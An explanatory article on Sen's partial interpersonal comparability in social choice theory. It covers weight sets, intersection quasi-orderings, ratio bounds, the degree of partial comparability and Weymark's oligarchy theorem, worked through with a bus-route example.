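# Ranking social options with a range of welfare weights: partial interpersonal comparability

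## The problem of weighing one person's gain against another's loss

Partial interpersonal comparability is the idea, in welfare economics and moral philosophy, that people can compare one person's gain with another's loss, but only roughly and within limits. Such comparisons are used to judge what is better for a group whose interests conflict. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave the idea a mathematical form in 1970, in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*. It belongs to social choice theory, which studies how to get from individuals' interests or preferences to a judgement for the whole group.

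Most policies help some people and harm others. Suppose a town can leave a bus route where it is (option x) or move it (option y), which would bring the bus to Ines's street and take it away from Karl's. The Pareto ranking, named after Vilfredo Pareto, avoids comparing the two of them. It puts one option at least as high as another only when it is at least as good for each person. Ines does better under y and Karl does better under x, so the Pareto ranking leaves the two options unranked. They would still be unranked if a thousand other people gained along with Ines and Karl's whole loss were a slightly longer walk. In his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen remarked that the criterion leaves out distribution altogether, because addressing distribution requires looking at conflicts of interest.

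### Why a sum needs a common unit

The obvious alternative is to add up everyone's welfare. Each person has a welfare function, which assigns a number to every option, with higher numbers for options that are better for that person. If Ines's function gives 4 to x and 8 to y, and Karl's gives 7 to x and 3 to y, both options total 11, so they look equally good.

But the totals depend on the size of Karl's points. If his scale had used points half the size, his numbers would have doubled to 14 and 6, although nothing about Karl would have changed. The totals would then be 18 for leaving the route alone and 14 for moving it. With points twice the size, his numbers would be 3.5 and 1.5, the totals would be 7.5 and 9.5, and moving the route would win. The sum has no meaning until someone settles how a point for Karl compares with a point for Ines.

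The problem remains even if each scale is a good one by itself. An ordinal scale records only the order of a person's options, while a cardinal scale also records how the differences between them compare. Suppose the town could run a minibus down both streets, and Ines's function gives this option 6. If her scale is cardinal, the minibus brings her half of what she would gain from the full move. Karl's function might give the minibus 5, which is half of his loss from the full move. Each of these statements concerns only one person, so no number of them can show how her half compares with his.

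Comparisons between people are mainly of two kinds. A unit comparison compares one person's gain or loss with another's, as in "Ines would gain more from the move than Karl would lose." A level comparison compares how well off people are, as in "With the bus where it is, Karl is better off than Ines." Levels can change while gains and losses stay the same. If we subtract 3 points from both of Ines's numbers, she has 1 under x and 5 under y, and her gain is still 4. Both totals fall by the same amount, so ranking the options by their sums gives the same result as before. But ranking them by their worst-off person now gives the opposite result. The lowest score was 4 under x and 3 under y, which favoured x, and it is now 1 under x and 3 under y, which favours y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the utilitarian sum as an example of a rule that unit comparisons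 make possible. Its example for level comparisons is maximin, which ranks options by their worst-off person.

Sen's 1970 proposal depends on the sum of people's welfare, so the relevant uncertainty is about units. It is convenient to fix each person's numbers at the start and keep them as the reference scale, here 4 and 8 for Ines and 7 and 3 for Karl. Any doubt about the size of the points then goes into welfare weights, which are positive numbers that multiply each person's welfare differences before anyone adds them. If Karl has a weight of 2 and Ines a weight of 1, his loss of 4 becomes a loss of 8 and her gain stays at 4, just as if his welfare were measured in points half the size. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so 2 and 1 give the same verdict as 10 and 5, and a weight has meaning only relative to its reference scale.

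### Robbins, Arrow and Nero

Economists in the utilitarian tradition that began with Jeremy Bentham, among them Francis Edgeworth, Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou, assumed that different people's welfare could be measured in a common unit. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins persuaded much of the profession that this assumption was unjustified. He argued that we cannot know other people's minds and, in words from 1938 that Sen quotes, that "no common denominator of feelings is possible". Pivato (2010) points out in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that Robbins considered such comparisons normative and without scientific content, but granted that normative analysis had an important role in economics. The profession went further than Robbins, and from the 1940s a "new welfare economics" tried to rely on the Pareto criterion alone.

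Kenneth Arrow built the exclusion into the foundations of social choice theory. He wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and he asked what a society could do with each person's ordering of the options and nothing else. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, sets out the conditions that Arrow placed on a procedure for turning those orderings into a social one:

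- It must yield a complete and transitive social ranking for every possible combination of individual orderings.
- Where everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the social ranking must agree.
- The social ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's strict preferences may always prevail.

Arrow proved that, with at least three options and a finite number of people (two or more), no procedure meets all of these conditions.

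Replacing each person's ordering with a cardinal welfare scale does not avoid the impossibility, as Sen proved in 1970. Roberts explains that comparing two of Ines's welfare differences requires at least three options, such as the old route, the new route and the minibus. The third condition allows only information about the two options being ranked, so it excludes these comparisons. But it still allows comparisons between people. If everyone's welfare is measured in a common unit, the sum of welfares satisfies all the conditions, once they are restated for welfare numbers.

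Theorists disagree about whether interpersonal comparisons are the only solution. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, reports that most social choice theorists now think they are not, because one can instead relax the condition that restricts attention to two options at a time. For example, *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), a paper on cuts in electricity generation, discusses full comparability and no comparability, then relaxes the condition to admit some outside reference information. Baccelli argues that relaxing the condition still introduces interpersonal comparisons, whether of welfare or of something else. If he is right, siding with Ines or Karl on principle requires comparing them in some respect.

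In 1970 the literature still recognised two positions, full comparability and none. Sen took Marshall as his example of the first and Robbins as his example of the second. He observed that people often make judgements that fit neither position, because they require some comparison of welfare between people but not an exact one. He set out to give these judgements a formal basis, with "a continuum of intermediate assumptions" between the two extremes.

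Sen's best-known illustration asks whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the loss of all the other Romans. Anyone who holds that welfare comparisons between people are meaningless cannot answer no. Nor does the Pareto criterion rank the fire against its absence, since Nero, by assumption, gained. Yet almost everyone readily answers no, even though almost none of them could say how many units of an ordinary Roman's welfare equal one unit of Nero's.

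Some invented numbers show why the exact rate does not matter. If Nero gains 100 points on the reference scale and each of 100,000 other Romans loses 10, the losses total a million points. The fire would be an improvement only if a point for Nero counted more than 10,000 times as much as a point for anybody else. A historian could therefore answer Sen's question without deciding whether Nero's points should count a third as much as other people's or fifty times as much.

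Sen's method makes a general rule of this. One admits a whole set of weightings, the weight set, and ranks one option at least as high as another only when every weighting in the set does so. If the set contains only one ratio of weights, the result is an ordinary weighted sum. If it contains every positive weight, little more than the Pareto ranking remains. The intermediate sets make up the continuum. (Sen (1972), in *Interpersonal Comparison and Partial Comparability*, published a one-page correction, which anyone working from the 1970 paper should have to hand.)

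### Unranked is not the same as equally good

A ranking of this kind usually leaves some pairs of options unranked. It is called a quasi-ordering, which means that it is reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if a is at least as good as b, and b as c, then a is at least as good as c), but need not be complete. A complete ranking ranks every pair. For Ines and Karl, the plain sum gives a complete ranking of any list of bus routes, because any two totals are either equal or one is larger. The Pareto ranking is a quasi-ordering that leaves x and y unranked.

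Now suppose the town's officials agree only that a point for Karl counts for at least half as much as a point for Ines and at most twice as much. If it counts for half as much, the move brings a gain of 4 against a weighted loss of 2, but if it counts for twice as much, the weighted loss is 8. The move is therefore a net gain under some admissible weightings and a net loss under others, so x and y are unranked.

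The options are not tied, as we can see by slightly improving one of them. Let y+ be the new route with a better shelter at the stop that both people use, worth 0.2 points to each. The table compares moving the route, with and without the better shelter, to leaving it where it is.

| Option | Ines | Karl | Against x, equal weights | Against x, Karl's weight from half to twice Ines's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
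| x: route stays | 4 | 7 | | |
| y: route moves | 8 | 3 | equally good (0) | unranked (+2 to −4) |
| y+: route moves, better shelter | 8.2 | 3.2 | better (+0.4) | unranked (+2.3 to −3.4) |

With equal weights, x and y are equally good. Since y+ is better than y, it is also better than x. With the range of weights, x and y+ remain unranked, even though Ines and Karl would both rather have the new route with the shelter than without it. An official who recorded each unranked pair as a tie would have x tied with both y and y+, and would have to conclude that y and y+ are also tied, although both people prefer y+.

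A large enough improvement makes the two options comparable. If a better version of the move gave Ines 12 and Karl 4, her gain of 8 would exceed his loss of 3 even if his loss counted double, so that version would rank above x. The size of the improvement needed depends on how wide the range of weights is.

*The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) cites Sen for the recommendation to accept incomplete social rankings, but objects that it often remains unclear how and why two options can be compared at all. The objection is fair against someone who accepts gaps and says no more, but it has less force against a ranking with a declared set of weights, because anyone can check a verdict by running through the weights. The paper also contains a result that makes ranking without interpersonal comparisons look worse. If a social ranking has no cycles, treats people impartially and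 makes no use of comparisons between them, every individual, including Nero, has a kind of veto, and an option that almost everybody favours may fail to rank above its rival.

### How much comparison is enough

In his Nobel lecture, Sen said that rather limited partial comparability will "quite often" be enough for social decisions, so the empirical work of comparing people can be less ambitious than its critics fear. Pivato gives examples closer to policy than Nero's: moving wealth from the fabulously rich to the abjectly poor, spending public money on disaster relief, and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. In each case, either far more people are on one side or each person on that side has much more at stake. Pivato grants that it is hard to say which of two people in roughly equal circumstances is happier. Sen supports "quite often" only with references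 to earlier papers, not a count of cases, and partial comparability can easily fail to settle a dispute between two people with similar stakes, as in the bus route example.

Sen also denied that the comparisons have to be about mental states, as Robbins's objection assumes. Even for mental states, Sen thought the objection overdone, and he cited the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that we can hardly understand other people's minds at all without comparing them with our own. Another reason he looked beyond mental states was that people adjust to deprivation. In a survey from Bengal in 1944, after the famine, he noticed that widows hardly ever reported being in "indifferent health", while many widowers complained of it. A scale built on such reports would rate the widows as much better off than they were. Sen preferred to compare what people are able to do and be, which he called their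 capabilities. John Rawls had proposed comparing resources that are useful to anyone, whatever their aims.

This removes the difficulty of seeing into other people's minds but raises another. Arrow noted in 1973, as Pivato recounts, that if well-being consists of health, wealth, freedom and other things, someone must say how to combine them into a single measure, and why the same measure should apply to two people with different aims in life. Sen again accepted an incomplete ranking in response. He said in the lecture that comparisons of advantage may be only partial, and often rest on the intersection of different points of view. If Karl is healthier and Ines has more money, an official who cares most about health and another who cares most about money will disagree about which of them is better off. If Karl is both healthier and richer, the two officials can agree that he is better off.

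## Computing the ranking from a set of weights

Once someone has chosen a weight set, computing Sen's ranking takes only arithmetic. Take two options, x and y, and n people whose welfare is on the reference scale. For each person i, let dᵢ be that person's welfare under x minus their welfare under y, so a positive dᵢ is a gain from having x instead of y. A weighting w gives each person a positive weight wᵢ, and the weighted sum of the differences is

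w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ.

The intersection ranking puts x at least as high as y when this sum is zero or more for every weighting in the weight set. The other relations follow by the standard definitions, which *Instances of Indeterminacy* (Piggins and Salles 2007) sets out for rankings with gaps. Option x is better than y if the ranking puts x at least as high as y but not the other way round. This means that no weighting gives a negative sum and at least one gives a positive sum, so x can be better than y even if some weightings give a sum of zero. The two are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, which means that the sum is zero under every weighting. They are unranked if neither is at least as good as the other.

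### Four properties of the ranking

The ranking is reflexive because an option compared with itself has differences of zero. It is also transitive. Suppose that x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. For any weighting in the set, the weighted sum for x against y is zero or more, and so is the sum for y against z. Adding the two sums cancels y's welfare numbers and gives the weighted sum for x against z, which must also be zero or more. This holds for every weighting in the set, so x ranks at least as high as z. The same argument would work for criteria other than weighted sums, provided that each is itself transitive. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), for example, derive an incomplete ranking from a set of evaluation functions instead of a set of weights.

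The ranking also contains the Pareto ranking. If nobody loses from having x instead of y, no dᵢ is negative, so the sum cannot be negative under any positive weights. If somebody also gains, the sum is positive under every weighting and x is better. This last step needs positive weights, because if every weighting gave Karl a weight of zero, an improvement for Karl alone would leave the sum at zero.

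Finally, shrinking the weight set can add "at least as good as" judgements but never remove one. A sum that is zero or more under all the original weightings is still zero or more under those that remain. A sum that was negative only under the removed weightings is now zero or more under all that remain, which adds a judgement. In the bus example, the officials could not rank the options while Karl's weight ran from half to twice Ines's. Suppose they agree that a point for Karl counts for at least as much as a point for Ines, so the range is now from 1 to 2. Moving the route brings Ines a gain of 4 and Karl a weighted loss of between 4 and 8, so leaving the route alone is better. If the officials then settle on equal weights, the gain and the loss are both 4, and the options are equally good. Narrowing the set can therefore weaken "better" to "equally good", but it cannot reverse the ranking,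 because the better option remains at least as good as the other.

### From the Pareto ranking to a complete one

If the weight set contains every positive weighting, the result is exactly the Pareto ranking. We already know that the ranking contains the Pareto ranking, so we only need to show that it contains nothing else. Suppose at least one person loses from having x instead of y. If we keep everyone else's weight at 1 and raise that person's weight, the weighted loss eventually exceeds everyone else's combined gains, however small the loss is, and the sum turns negative. So x is not at least as good as y. With the invented numbers for Nero, this happens once his weight passes 10,000, which is why he has a veto when all weights are allowed.

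At the other limit, the set contains a single weighting. The weighted sum is then one number, which is either at least zero or at most zero, so the ranking is complete. Roberts reports a 1977 theorem by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers that explains why this case is so prominent in the theory. If differences in welfare are comparable between people but levels are not, the only rules that satisfy Arrow's conditions, restated for welfare numbers, are weighted sums with fixed weights. If the rule must also treat people symmetrically, the weights must be equal. When two options have the same sum, the rule may still rank them by something other than welfare. So if we keep Arrow's conditions and can compare only differences in welfare between people, we need a single weighting to get a complete ranking.

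If a set contains two weightings that are not multiples of each other, we can always invent a pair of options that they rank differently. But a town only has to rank the options it has, and its ranking of these may be complete even if the weight set is wide.

For two people, the ranking can be shown on a graph with Ines's welfare on the horizontal axis and Karl's on the vertical. Each weighting gives a straight line through x, made up of all the points with the same weighted sum as x. The line slopes downwards, and its steepness depends on the weights. As the weights run through their range, the line sweeps out two wedges, one above and to the left of x and the other below and to the right. Options inside the wedges are unranked against x, options above both wedges are better than x, and options below both are worse. The wedges shrink to a line when there is only one weighting, and widen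 until only the Pareto ranking is left when all positive weightings are allowed. Piggins and Salles adapt a similar figure from Sen. Their axes measure two aspects of one person's life, such as health and literacy, but the geometry is the same for two people.

### Why the extreme weightings are enough

A weight set usually contains infinitely many weightings, but we need to check only a few of them. Suppose the weighted sum is zero or more under two weightings, w and v. We can mix these by multiplying each by a non-negative number (not both zero) and adding the results person by person. The weighted sum under the mixture is the same mixture of the two original sums, so it is also zero or more. We could therefore add every such mixture to the weight set without changing any verdict.

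A set that contains all its mixtures is a convex cone. Pivato describes Sen's model as a weighted sum of welfares whose weights are an unknown member of a convex cone. Only the edges of the cone matter for the ranking, because every other weighting is a mixture of them. This holds even if the set excludes an edge, because a sum that is zero or more arbitrarily close to the edge cannot be negative on it. The cone for Ines and Karl has two edges, one where Karl's weight is half of Ines's and one where it is twice hers.

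This can save a committee some argument. Suppose a change to the timetable affects five people, and the differences between x and y are +6, +3, −2, −1 and 0. Three committee members propose different weights:

| Proposed weights | Weighted sum of differences |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 − 0 + 3 − 2 − 1 = +6 |
| 1, 1, 2, 4, 1 | 6 + 3 − 4 − 4 = +1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3, 1 | 6 + 6 − 6 − 3 = +3 |

All three proposals rank x higher, so any average of them does too, and the members can rank this pair without agreeing on weights.

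The compromise does have to be an ordinary average. In another case, with three people, the proposals might be (1, 1, 4) and (1, 4, 1), and the differences −4.5, +1 and +1. Each proposal gives a weighted sum of +0.5, and so does their ordinary average, (1, 2.5, 2.5). But if the committee takes the geometric mean of each person's weights, it gets (1, 2, 2), and the sum is −0.5. The geometric mean is outside the cone, so it can give a different ranking even when both proposals give the same one.

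### Checking with a linear programme

Officials may find it easier to state conditions on the weights than to list weightings. A computer can then check the ranking with a linear programme, a standard method for finding the lowest or highest value of a weighted sum when the unknowns, here the weights, must satisfy linear conditions. The steps for each pair of options are as follows.

1. Write the conditions on the weights as linear inequalities. For a ratio bound of r, it is enough to require t ≤ wᵢ ≤ rt for each person, where t is one extra unknown that serves as a floor for all the weights.
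2. Fix the overall size of the weights, for instance by making them add up to 1. Without this step, doubling all the weights would double any negative sum, so there would be no lowest value to find.
3. Find the lowest and the highest values of w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ.
4. Read off the verdict from the table below.

| Lowest value | Highest value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or more | Above zero | x is better |
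| Zero | Zero | Equally good |
| Below zero | Zero or less | y is better |
| Below zero | Above zero | Unranked |

Ten options make 45 pairs, so the whole ranking takes 90 small programmes. The software also returns the weights that produce each lowest and highest value. These are worth publishing because, for an unranked pair, they include an example of weights that favour each option, and people can then argue about whether those weights are reasonable.

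### A shortcut for a ratio bound

If the only condition is that nobody's weight may be more than r times anybody else's, we don't need the programme. Option x is at least as good as y exactly when G ≥ rL, where G is the sum of all the gains from having x instead of y, and L is the sum of all the losses, written as a positive number.

To prove this, take any admissible weighting and let m be its smallest weight. Everyone who gains has weight at least m, so the weighted gains are at least mG. Everyone who loses has weight at most rm, so the weighted losses are at most rmL. The weighted sum is therefore at least m(G − rL), which cannot be negative if G ≥ rL. Now suppose that G < rL. Give weight r to everyone who loses and weight 1 to everyone else. The bound allows these weights, and the weighted sum is G − rL, which is negative. So x is not at least as good as y.

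Swapping the two options in the same argument shows that y is at least as good as x exactly when L ≥ rG. The pair is unranked when neither condition holds. If there are both gains and losses, this means that G/L lies strictly between 1/r and r.

In the five-person example, G is 6 + 3 = 9 and L is 2 + 1 = 3. The person with a difference of zero drops out. If we set the smallest weight at 1, the results for four bounds are:

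| Ratio bound r | Lowest sum (9 − 3r) | Highest sum (9r − 3) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | x is better |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | x is better |
| 3 | 0 | 24 | x is better |
| 4 | −3 | 33 | Unranked |

The ranking holds up to r = 3. We can pair the first person's gain of 6 with the third person's loss of 2, and the second person's gain of 3 with the fourth person's loss of 1. Each gain is three times the loss paired with it, so the losses cannot outweigh the gains unless some loser's weight is more than three times a gainer's.

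The shortcut implies that when r is greater than 1, two options are equally good only if each person is exactly as well off under one as under the other. For x and y to be equally good, G would have to be at least rL and L at least rG, which is possible only if both are zero.

The ratio G/L does not depend on r, so an analyst can publish it for each pair and let readers apply their own bound. This is more informative than reporting only whether the pair is ranked, especially when the ratio is close to the bound. In the example, x is better at a bound of 3 and unranked at 3.01, and nobody who chooses 3 is likely to have a good reason for rejecting 3.01. Piggins and Salles discuss this kind of objection to rankings with sharply bounded gaps. If an option gets gradually worse, it seems odd that there should be an exact point at which it stops being better than a fixed alternative. But when a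 pair has a ratio of 30, the exact cutoff matters very little to anyone whose bound is around 3.

Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, characterised the minimum interpersonal comparison needed to rank any two social states, using a variant in which people count for more on the pairs they feel strongly about. Pivato lists Fine among others who developed Sen's approach.

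### Ranking a whole list

The earlier bus options show how the shortcut works on a list. Leaving the route alone gives Ines 4 and Karl 7, moving it gives them 8 and 3, and the minibus gives them 6 and 5. The express, the much better version of the move, gives them 12 and 4. It is better than the ordinary move for both people. Compared with the minibus, its gains are 6 and its losses are 1. Compared with the old route, its gains are 8 and its losses are 3, a ratio of about 2.7.

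With a bound of 2, the express is therefore better than each of the other three options. Those three are unranked among themselves, because in each comparison Ines's gain equals Karl's loss. So the town has a best option even though half of the six pairs are unranked.

With a bound of 3, the express and the old route become unranked. The old route is also unranked against the ordinary move, although the express is better than the ordinary move for both people. Piggins and Salles point out that being unranked is symmetric but not generally transitive, so we cannot group unranked options together and treat them as interchangeable. The town now has no single best option and needs a further rule if it has to choose.

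### Adding what else is known about the weights

A ratio bound treats everyone alike, but officials often know more, and the extra knowledge can restore a ranking. At a bound of 4, the five-person pair is unranked because the lowest sum is −3. Suppose the officials also agree that a point for the first person counts for at least as much as a point for the third, perhaps because the first is much poorer. This condition rules out the weighting that produced the −3, which gave the third person a weight of 4 and the first a weight of 1. The lowest sum rises to +3, so x is better. With this condition, x remains better up to a bound of 7.

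Officials may also give everyone in a group the same weight. If the second and fourth people belong to one group, her gain of 3 and his loss of 1 become a net gain of 2 before weighting. G is then 8 and L is 2, so the ranking holds for bounds up to 4 instead of 3. Weighting groups instead of individuals makes options easier to rank, but partly because gains cancel losses within each group, so an analyst who does this should have a reason to think that the members' points count equally.

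### A range for each weight is wider than it looks

Letting each person's weight vary between a half and 2 gives a ratio bound of 4, not 2, because one person can have a weight of 2 while another has a weight of a half. In general, letting each weight vary between 1/s and s permits ratios up to s². In the five-person example, weights between a half and 2 give a lowest sum of half of 9 minus twice 3, which is −1.5, so the pair is unranked. With a ratio bound of 2, x would be better. To get a bound of r, officials can let each weight vary between 1/√r and √r, which for a bound of 2 means between about 0.71 and 1.41.

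Fixing one person's weight at 1 solves the problem only when there are two people, as with Ines and Karl. With five people, the weights of any two of the other four can differ by a factor of 4, and the ranking can depend on whose weight is fixed. Suppose the others' weights may again vary between a half and 2. If the first person's weight is fixed, the lowest sum is 6 + 1.5 − 4 − 2 = 1.5, so x is better. If the fifth person's weight is fixed instead, the lowest sum is 3 + 1.5 − 4 − 2 = −1.5, and the pair is unranked, even though the change does not affect the fifth person. Bounding the ratio between every two people's weights avoids this arbitrariness.

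### Sen's degree of partial comparability

Sen also proposed a single number, the degree of partial comparability, to measure how much comparability a set of weights contains. Its formal theory is in chapter 7*, "Aggregation Quasi-Orderings", of his book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). The account below reconstructs it in terms of weights, so the chapter is the source to quote for Sen's own conditions and theorems.

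The degree of partial comparability is an average over all pairs of people. The value for each pair is the lowest ratio of their weights in the weight set divided by the highest. This value is 1 if the ratio is exact and 0 if it is unrestricted. With a ratio bound of r, the ratio for each pair runs from 1/r to r, so the degree is 1/r². A bound of 2 gives a degree of 1/4, and a bound of 10 gives 1/100.

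Unlike the bound r, the degree has the advantage of not depending on the reference scale. If we halve the size of Karl's points, we must adjust the lowest and highest values of his weight by the same factor, so their ratio does not change.

For a ratio bound, the earlier test implies that a pair is ranked exactly when the degree is at least (min(G, L)/max(G, L))². In the five-person example, this threshold is (3/9)² = 1/9. The ranking of a whole list of options is complete if the degree is at least the largest threshold among all the pairs, so it can be complete even if the degree is far below 1.

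The average can be misleading if some people are much easier to compare than others. Suppose the first two of three people are exactly comparable, while the third person's weight may be anything from a tenth of theirs to ten times theirs. The results for the three pairs are 1, 0.01 and 0.01, and the average is 0.34. A uniform ratio bound of about 1.7 gives the same degree. But if a plan gives the first person 3 points and the third person loses 1, it is an improvement under the uniform bound and unranked under the uneven set. If the first person gains 1.2 points and the second loses 1, the plan is ranked only under the uneven set.

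Symmetry conditions exclude such cases. A weak condition requires the result to be the same for every pair of people, so the average equals the result for each pair. A strong condition also requires that, on some reference scale, the ratio has the same highest value, r, for every pair, whichever of the two people comes first. The ratio for each pair then ranges from 1/r to r.

Even for two people, the degree alone does not determine the ranking. The degree is 1/4 whether Karl's weight runs from half to twice Ines's or from twice to eight times hers. The first range leaves the original bus options unranked, while the second makes leaving the route alone better. Each range satisfies the strong condition on a suitable scale, but the two scales differ.

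With three or more people, using the same scale is still not enough. Suppose one weight set consists of (3, 1, 1), (1, 3, 1), (1, 1, 3) and all their mixtures. The highest ratio for every pair is 3, so the degree is 1/9. A second set contains every weighting with a ratio bound of 2.5, so its degree is higher, at 0.16. A plan takes 1 point from each of the first two people and gives the third person 4.5. In the first set, the lowest weighted sum is 4.5 − 3 − 1 = 0.5, so the plan is an improvement. In the second set, both losers can have a weight of 2.5 while the third person has a weight of 1, and the sum is then 4.5 − 5 = −0.5. The set with the higher degree therefore leaves the plan unranked. This can happen because the degree depends only on the ratios between pairs of people, which don't show which weights can be high together.

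If two sets each contain every weighting that their ratio bounds allow, on the same reference scale, the set with the higher degree lies inside the other and so ranks at least as many pairs. How many more it ranks depends on the options. A bound of 1.01 gives a degree of about 0.98, but the original bus options remain unranked because Ines's gain exactly equals Karl's loss. Nero's fire still ranks below no fire with a bound of 10,000, which gives a degree of one hundred-millionth.

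## What the scale factors mean

Giving Karl a weight of 2 has the same effect on a weighted sum as doubling all his welfare numbers. Whether the doubling should be allowed to change the ranking depends on how well we can compare his welfare with Ines's. If we cannot compare them at all, the size of his points is arbitrary and the ranking should not depend on it. Social choice theorists therefore state assumptions about comparability by listing the rescalings of people's welfare numbers that must leave the social ranking unchanged. A longer list means that the ranking can use less information.

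### Comparability as a list of rescalings

If each person's scale is cardinal, we can replace each of person i's welfare numbers, u, with αᵢ + βᵢu, where βᵢ is positive, without changing the order of that person's welfare differences. The number αᵢ moves the zero of the scale, and βᵢ, the scale factor, changes the size of its unit. The main assumptions that Roberts sets out differ in how freely αᵢ and βᵢ may vary from person to person.

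| Assumption | Rescalings that must not change the ranking | Comparisons between people that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Non-comparability | Any αᵢ and any positive βᵢ for each person | None |
| Unit comparability | Any αᵢ for each person, but the same β for everyone | Gains and losses |
| Full comparability | The same α and the same β for everyone | Gains, losses and levels |

The plain sum passes the test for unit comparability. If we add 10 to all of Karl's numbers and then triple everyone's, the option with the larger total still has the larger total. The sum fails the test for non-comparability, because doubling Karl's numbers alone can change which option has the larger total, as in the bus example at the start.

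Even full comparability limits how a rule can respond to inequality and to the overall level of welfare. Suppose a rule for two people ranks welfares of 10 and 10 equal to 8 and 14. Roberts shows that it must then also rank 10 and 10 equal to 9 and 12, and to 6 and 18, because a common change of zero and unit turns each of these comparisons into the others. The rule therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. Its ranking also cannot depend on whether the whole society is destitute or rich, since adding the same constant to everyone's numbers must leave the ranking unchanged.

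A list of rescalings can define what information is available only if it meets three conditions. It must include the rescaling that leaves the numbers unchanged. It must include the reverse of every rescaling on the list. It must also include the result of applying any two of them in succession. The list needs all three conditions to sort the possible sets of numbers into separate groups whose members all carry the same information.

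### Small steps add up

Partial unit comparability seems to belong between the first two rows of the table. Each person's zero could still be set independently, and scale factors could differ between people, but nobody's factor could be more than r times anybody else's. Setting r to 1 gives unit comparability, and removing the limit gives non-comparability.

For every finite r above 1, however, the list violates the last of the three conditions. If r is 2, the list includes doubling Karl's numbers while leaving Ines's unchanged. Doing this twice multiplies his numbers by 4, which the list does not include.

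The express bus is an example of this problem. Compared with the old route, it gives Ines 8 more points and Karl 3 fewer. The table shows the results of doubling Karl's numbers three times and reapplying a ratio bound of 2 after each doubling.

| Doublings | Karl's numbers (express, old route) | Karl's loss | Verdict with a bound of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 7 | 3 | Express is better |
| 1 | 8, 14 | 6 | Unranked |
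| 2 | 16, 28 | 12 | Unranked |
| 3 | 32, 56 | 24 | Old route is better |

If every permitted step must leave the ranking unchanged, all four rows must have the same verdict. With more permitted steps, we can multiply Karl's numbers by any factor, even if r is very close to 1. With a bound of 1.01, 70 steps are enough to double them. So requiring invariance at every step gives non-comparability for every r above 1.

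### What an incomplete ranking can do without comparisons

No complete ranking meets Arrow's conditions when welfare is non-comparable between people. Weymark (1984) proved in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* that leaving some pairs of options unranked does very little to avoid this problem.

Weymark starts from people's complete orderings, with no welfare numbers. His result still applies to cardinal welfare numbers that we cannot compare between people, because a rule that considers two options at a time can use only the order of those numbers.

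The theorem drops Arrow's ban on a dictator but keeps his other conditions, and it replaces the complete social ranking with a quasi-ordering, which can leave some pairs of options unranked. If there are at least three options and finitely many people, there must then be exactly one group, called an oligarchy, with two powers. If all its members strictly prefer x to y, x ranks strictly above y in the social ranking. If even one member strictly prefers x to y, y cannot rank at least as high as x. So when two members have opposite strict preferences over a pair, the pair is unranked.

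The proof starts with the smallest decisive group, meaning the smallest group such that society strictly prefers one option to another whenever all the group's members do. Suppose some but not all members prefer x to y, but society ranks y at least as high as x. Society's ranking of x and y cannot depend on other options, so we can add a third option, w, and choose where people rank it. Suppose the members who prefer x to y place w between the two, the other members place w below both, and everyone outside the group prefers w to y. All the members prefer x to w, so society does too, and by transitivity society also prefers y to w. Only the members who did not prefer x to y prefer y to w. By a standard lemma, a group that prevails on one pair when everyone else opposes it is decisive on all pairs. These members would therefore form a smaller decisive group, which contradicts the assumption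 that the original group was the smallest.

Arrow's dictator is an oligarchy with one member. If the rule treats everybody alike, the oligarchy is the whole population. Weymark shows that if an option is also socially better whenever somebody gains and nobody loses, the only possible rule is the Pareto ranking. Nero therefore regains his veto if invariance is required at every step, whatever the value of r.

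Allan Gibbard, who first proved an oligarchy theorem for complete rankings, objected that when everyone belongs to the oligarchy, decision is "paralyzed by the slightest controversy". Duddy and Piggins (2016) quote this remark in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness* and propose a softer form of incompleteness, in which "x is better than y" can be true to a degree. On one such rule, the degree is the proportion of people who prefer x, so a single objector can keep it below 1 but cannot reduce it to 0. Under some definitions of transitivity for degrees, however, each person regains a full veto. The rule also ignores how much each person gains or loses. If 51 people would each save a minute and 49 would each lose an hour, it favours the 51. Avoiding this requires some comparison of gains and losses, which supports the view of Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*,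 that richer information about welfare is the most promising way out of Arrow's result.

### Fixing a reference scale

A weight set avoids the collapse because it applies the range of factors only once, to one reference scale. Someone who starts with different numbers and uses the same weights need not reach the same ranking.

As with the degree of partial comparability, if Karl's unit changes, his weights must change to match. If his numbers double, his weights halve, so a range from half to twice Ines's weight becomes a range from a quarter of her weight to her full weight, and the express is still better. Doubling the numbers but keeping the old range of weights would change the assumptions about Karl as well as the units.

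A ratio bound therefore has no definite meaning by itself. The first two rows of the table above use the same bound and the same people, but the express is better in one and unranked in the other. Anyone who reports a bound of 2 should also say what a point stands for.

The choice of reference scale might still settle a comparison that the weight set is meant only to bound. One way to check is to restate the weight set as a claim about real changes in people's lives. The officials might say that Karl's loss from the ordinary move matters at least half as much as Ines's gain from it, and at most twice as much. Both changes are worth 4 points on the reference scale, so this claim gives the original range of weights, but it would mean the same on any other scale. If the officials can defend the claim in this form, the scale is only a way of doing the arithmetic; otherwise, it contains a comparison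 that nobody has defended.

Automatic scaling often fails this check. Suppose an analyst scores each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. Over the four bus options, one point on the new scale equals 8 of Ines's old points but only 4 of Karl's. A bound of 2 now implies that the gap between Karl's best and worst options matters between half and twice as much as the gap between Ines's. That may be true, but the rescaling is no evidence for it. The express now brings a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.75, so at a bound of 2 it is unranked against the old route, although it was better on the reference scale.

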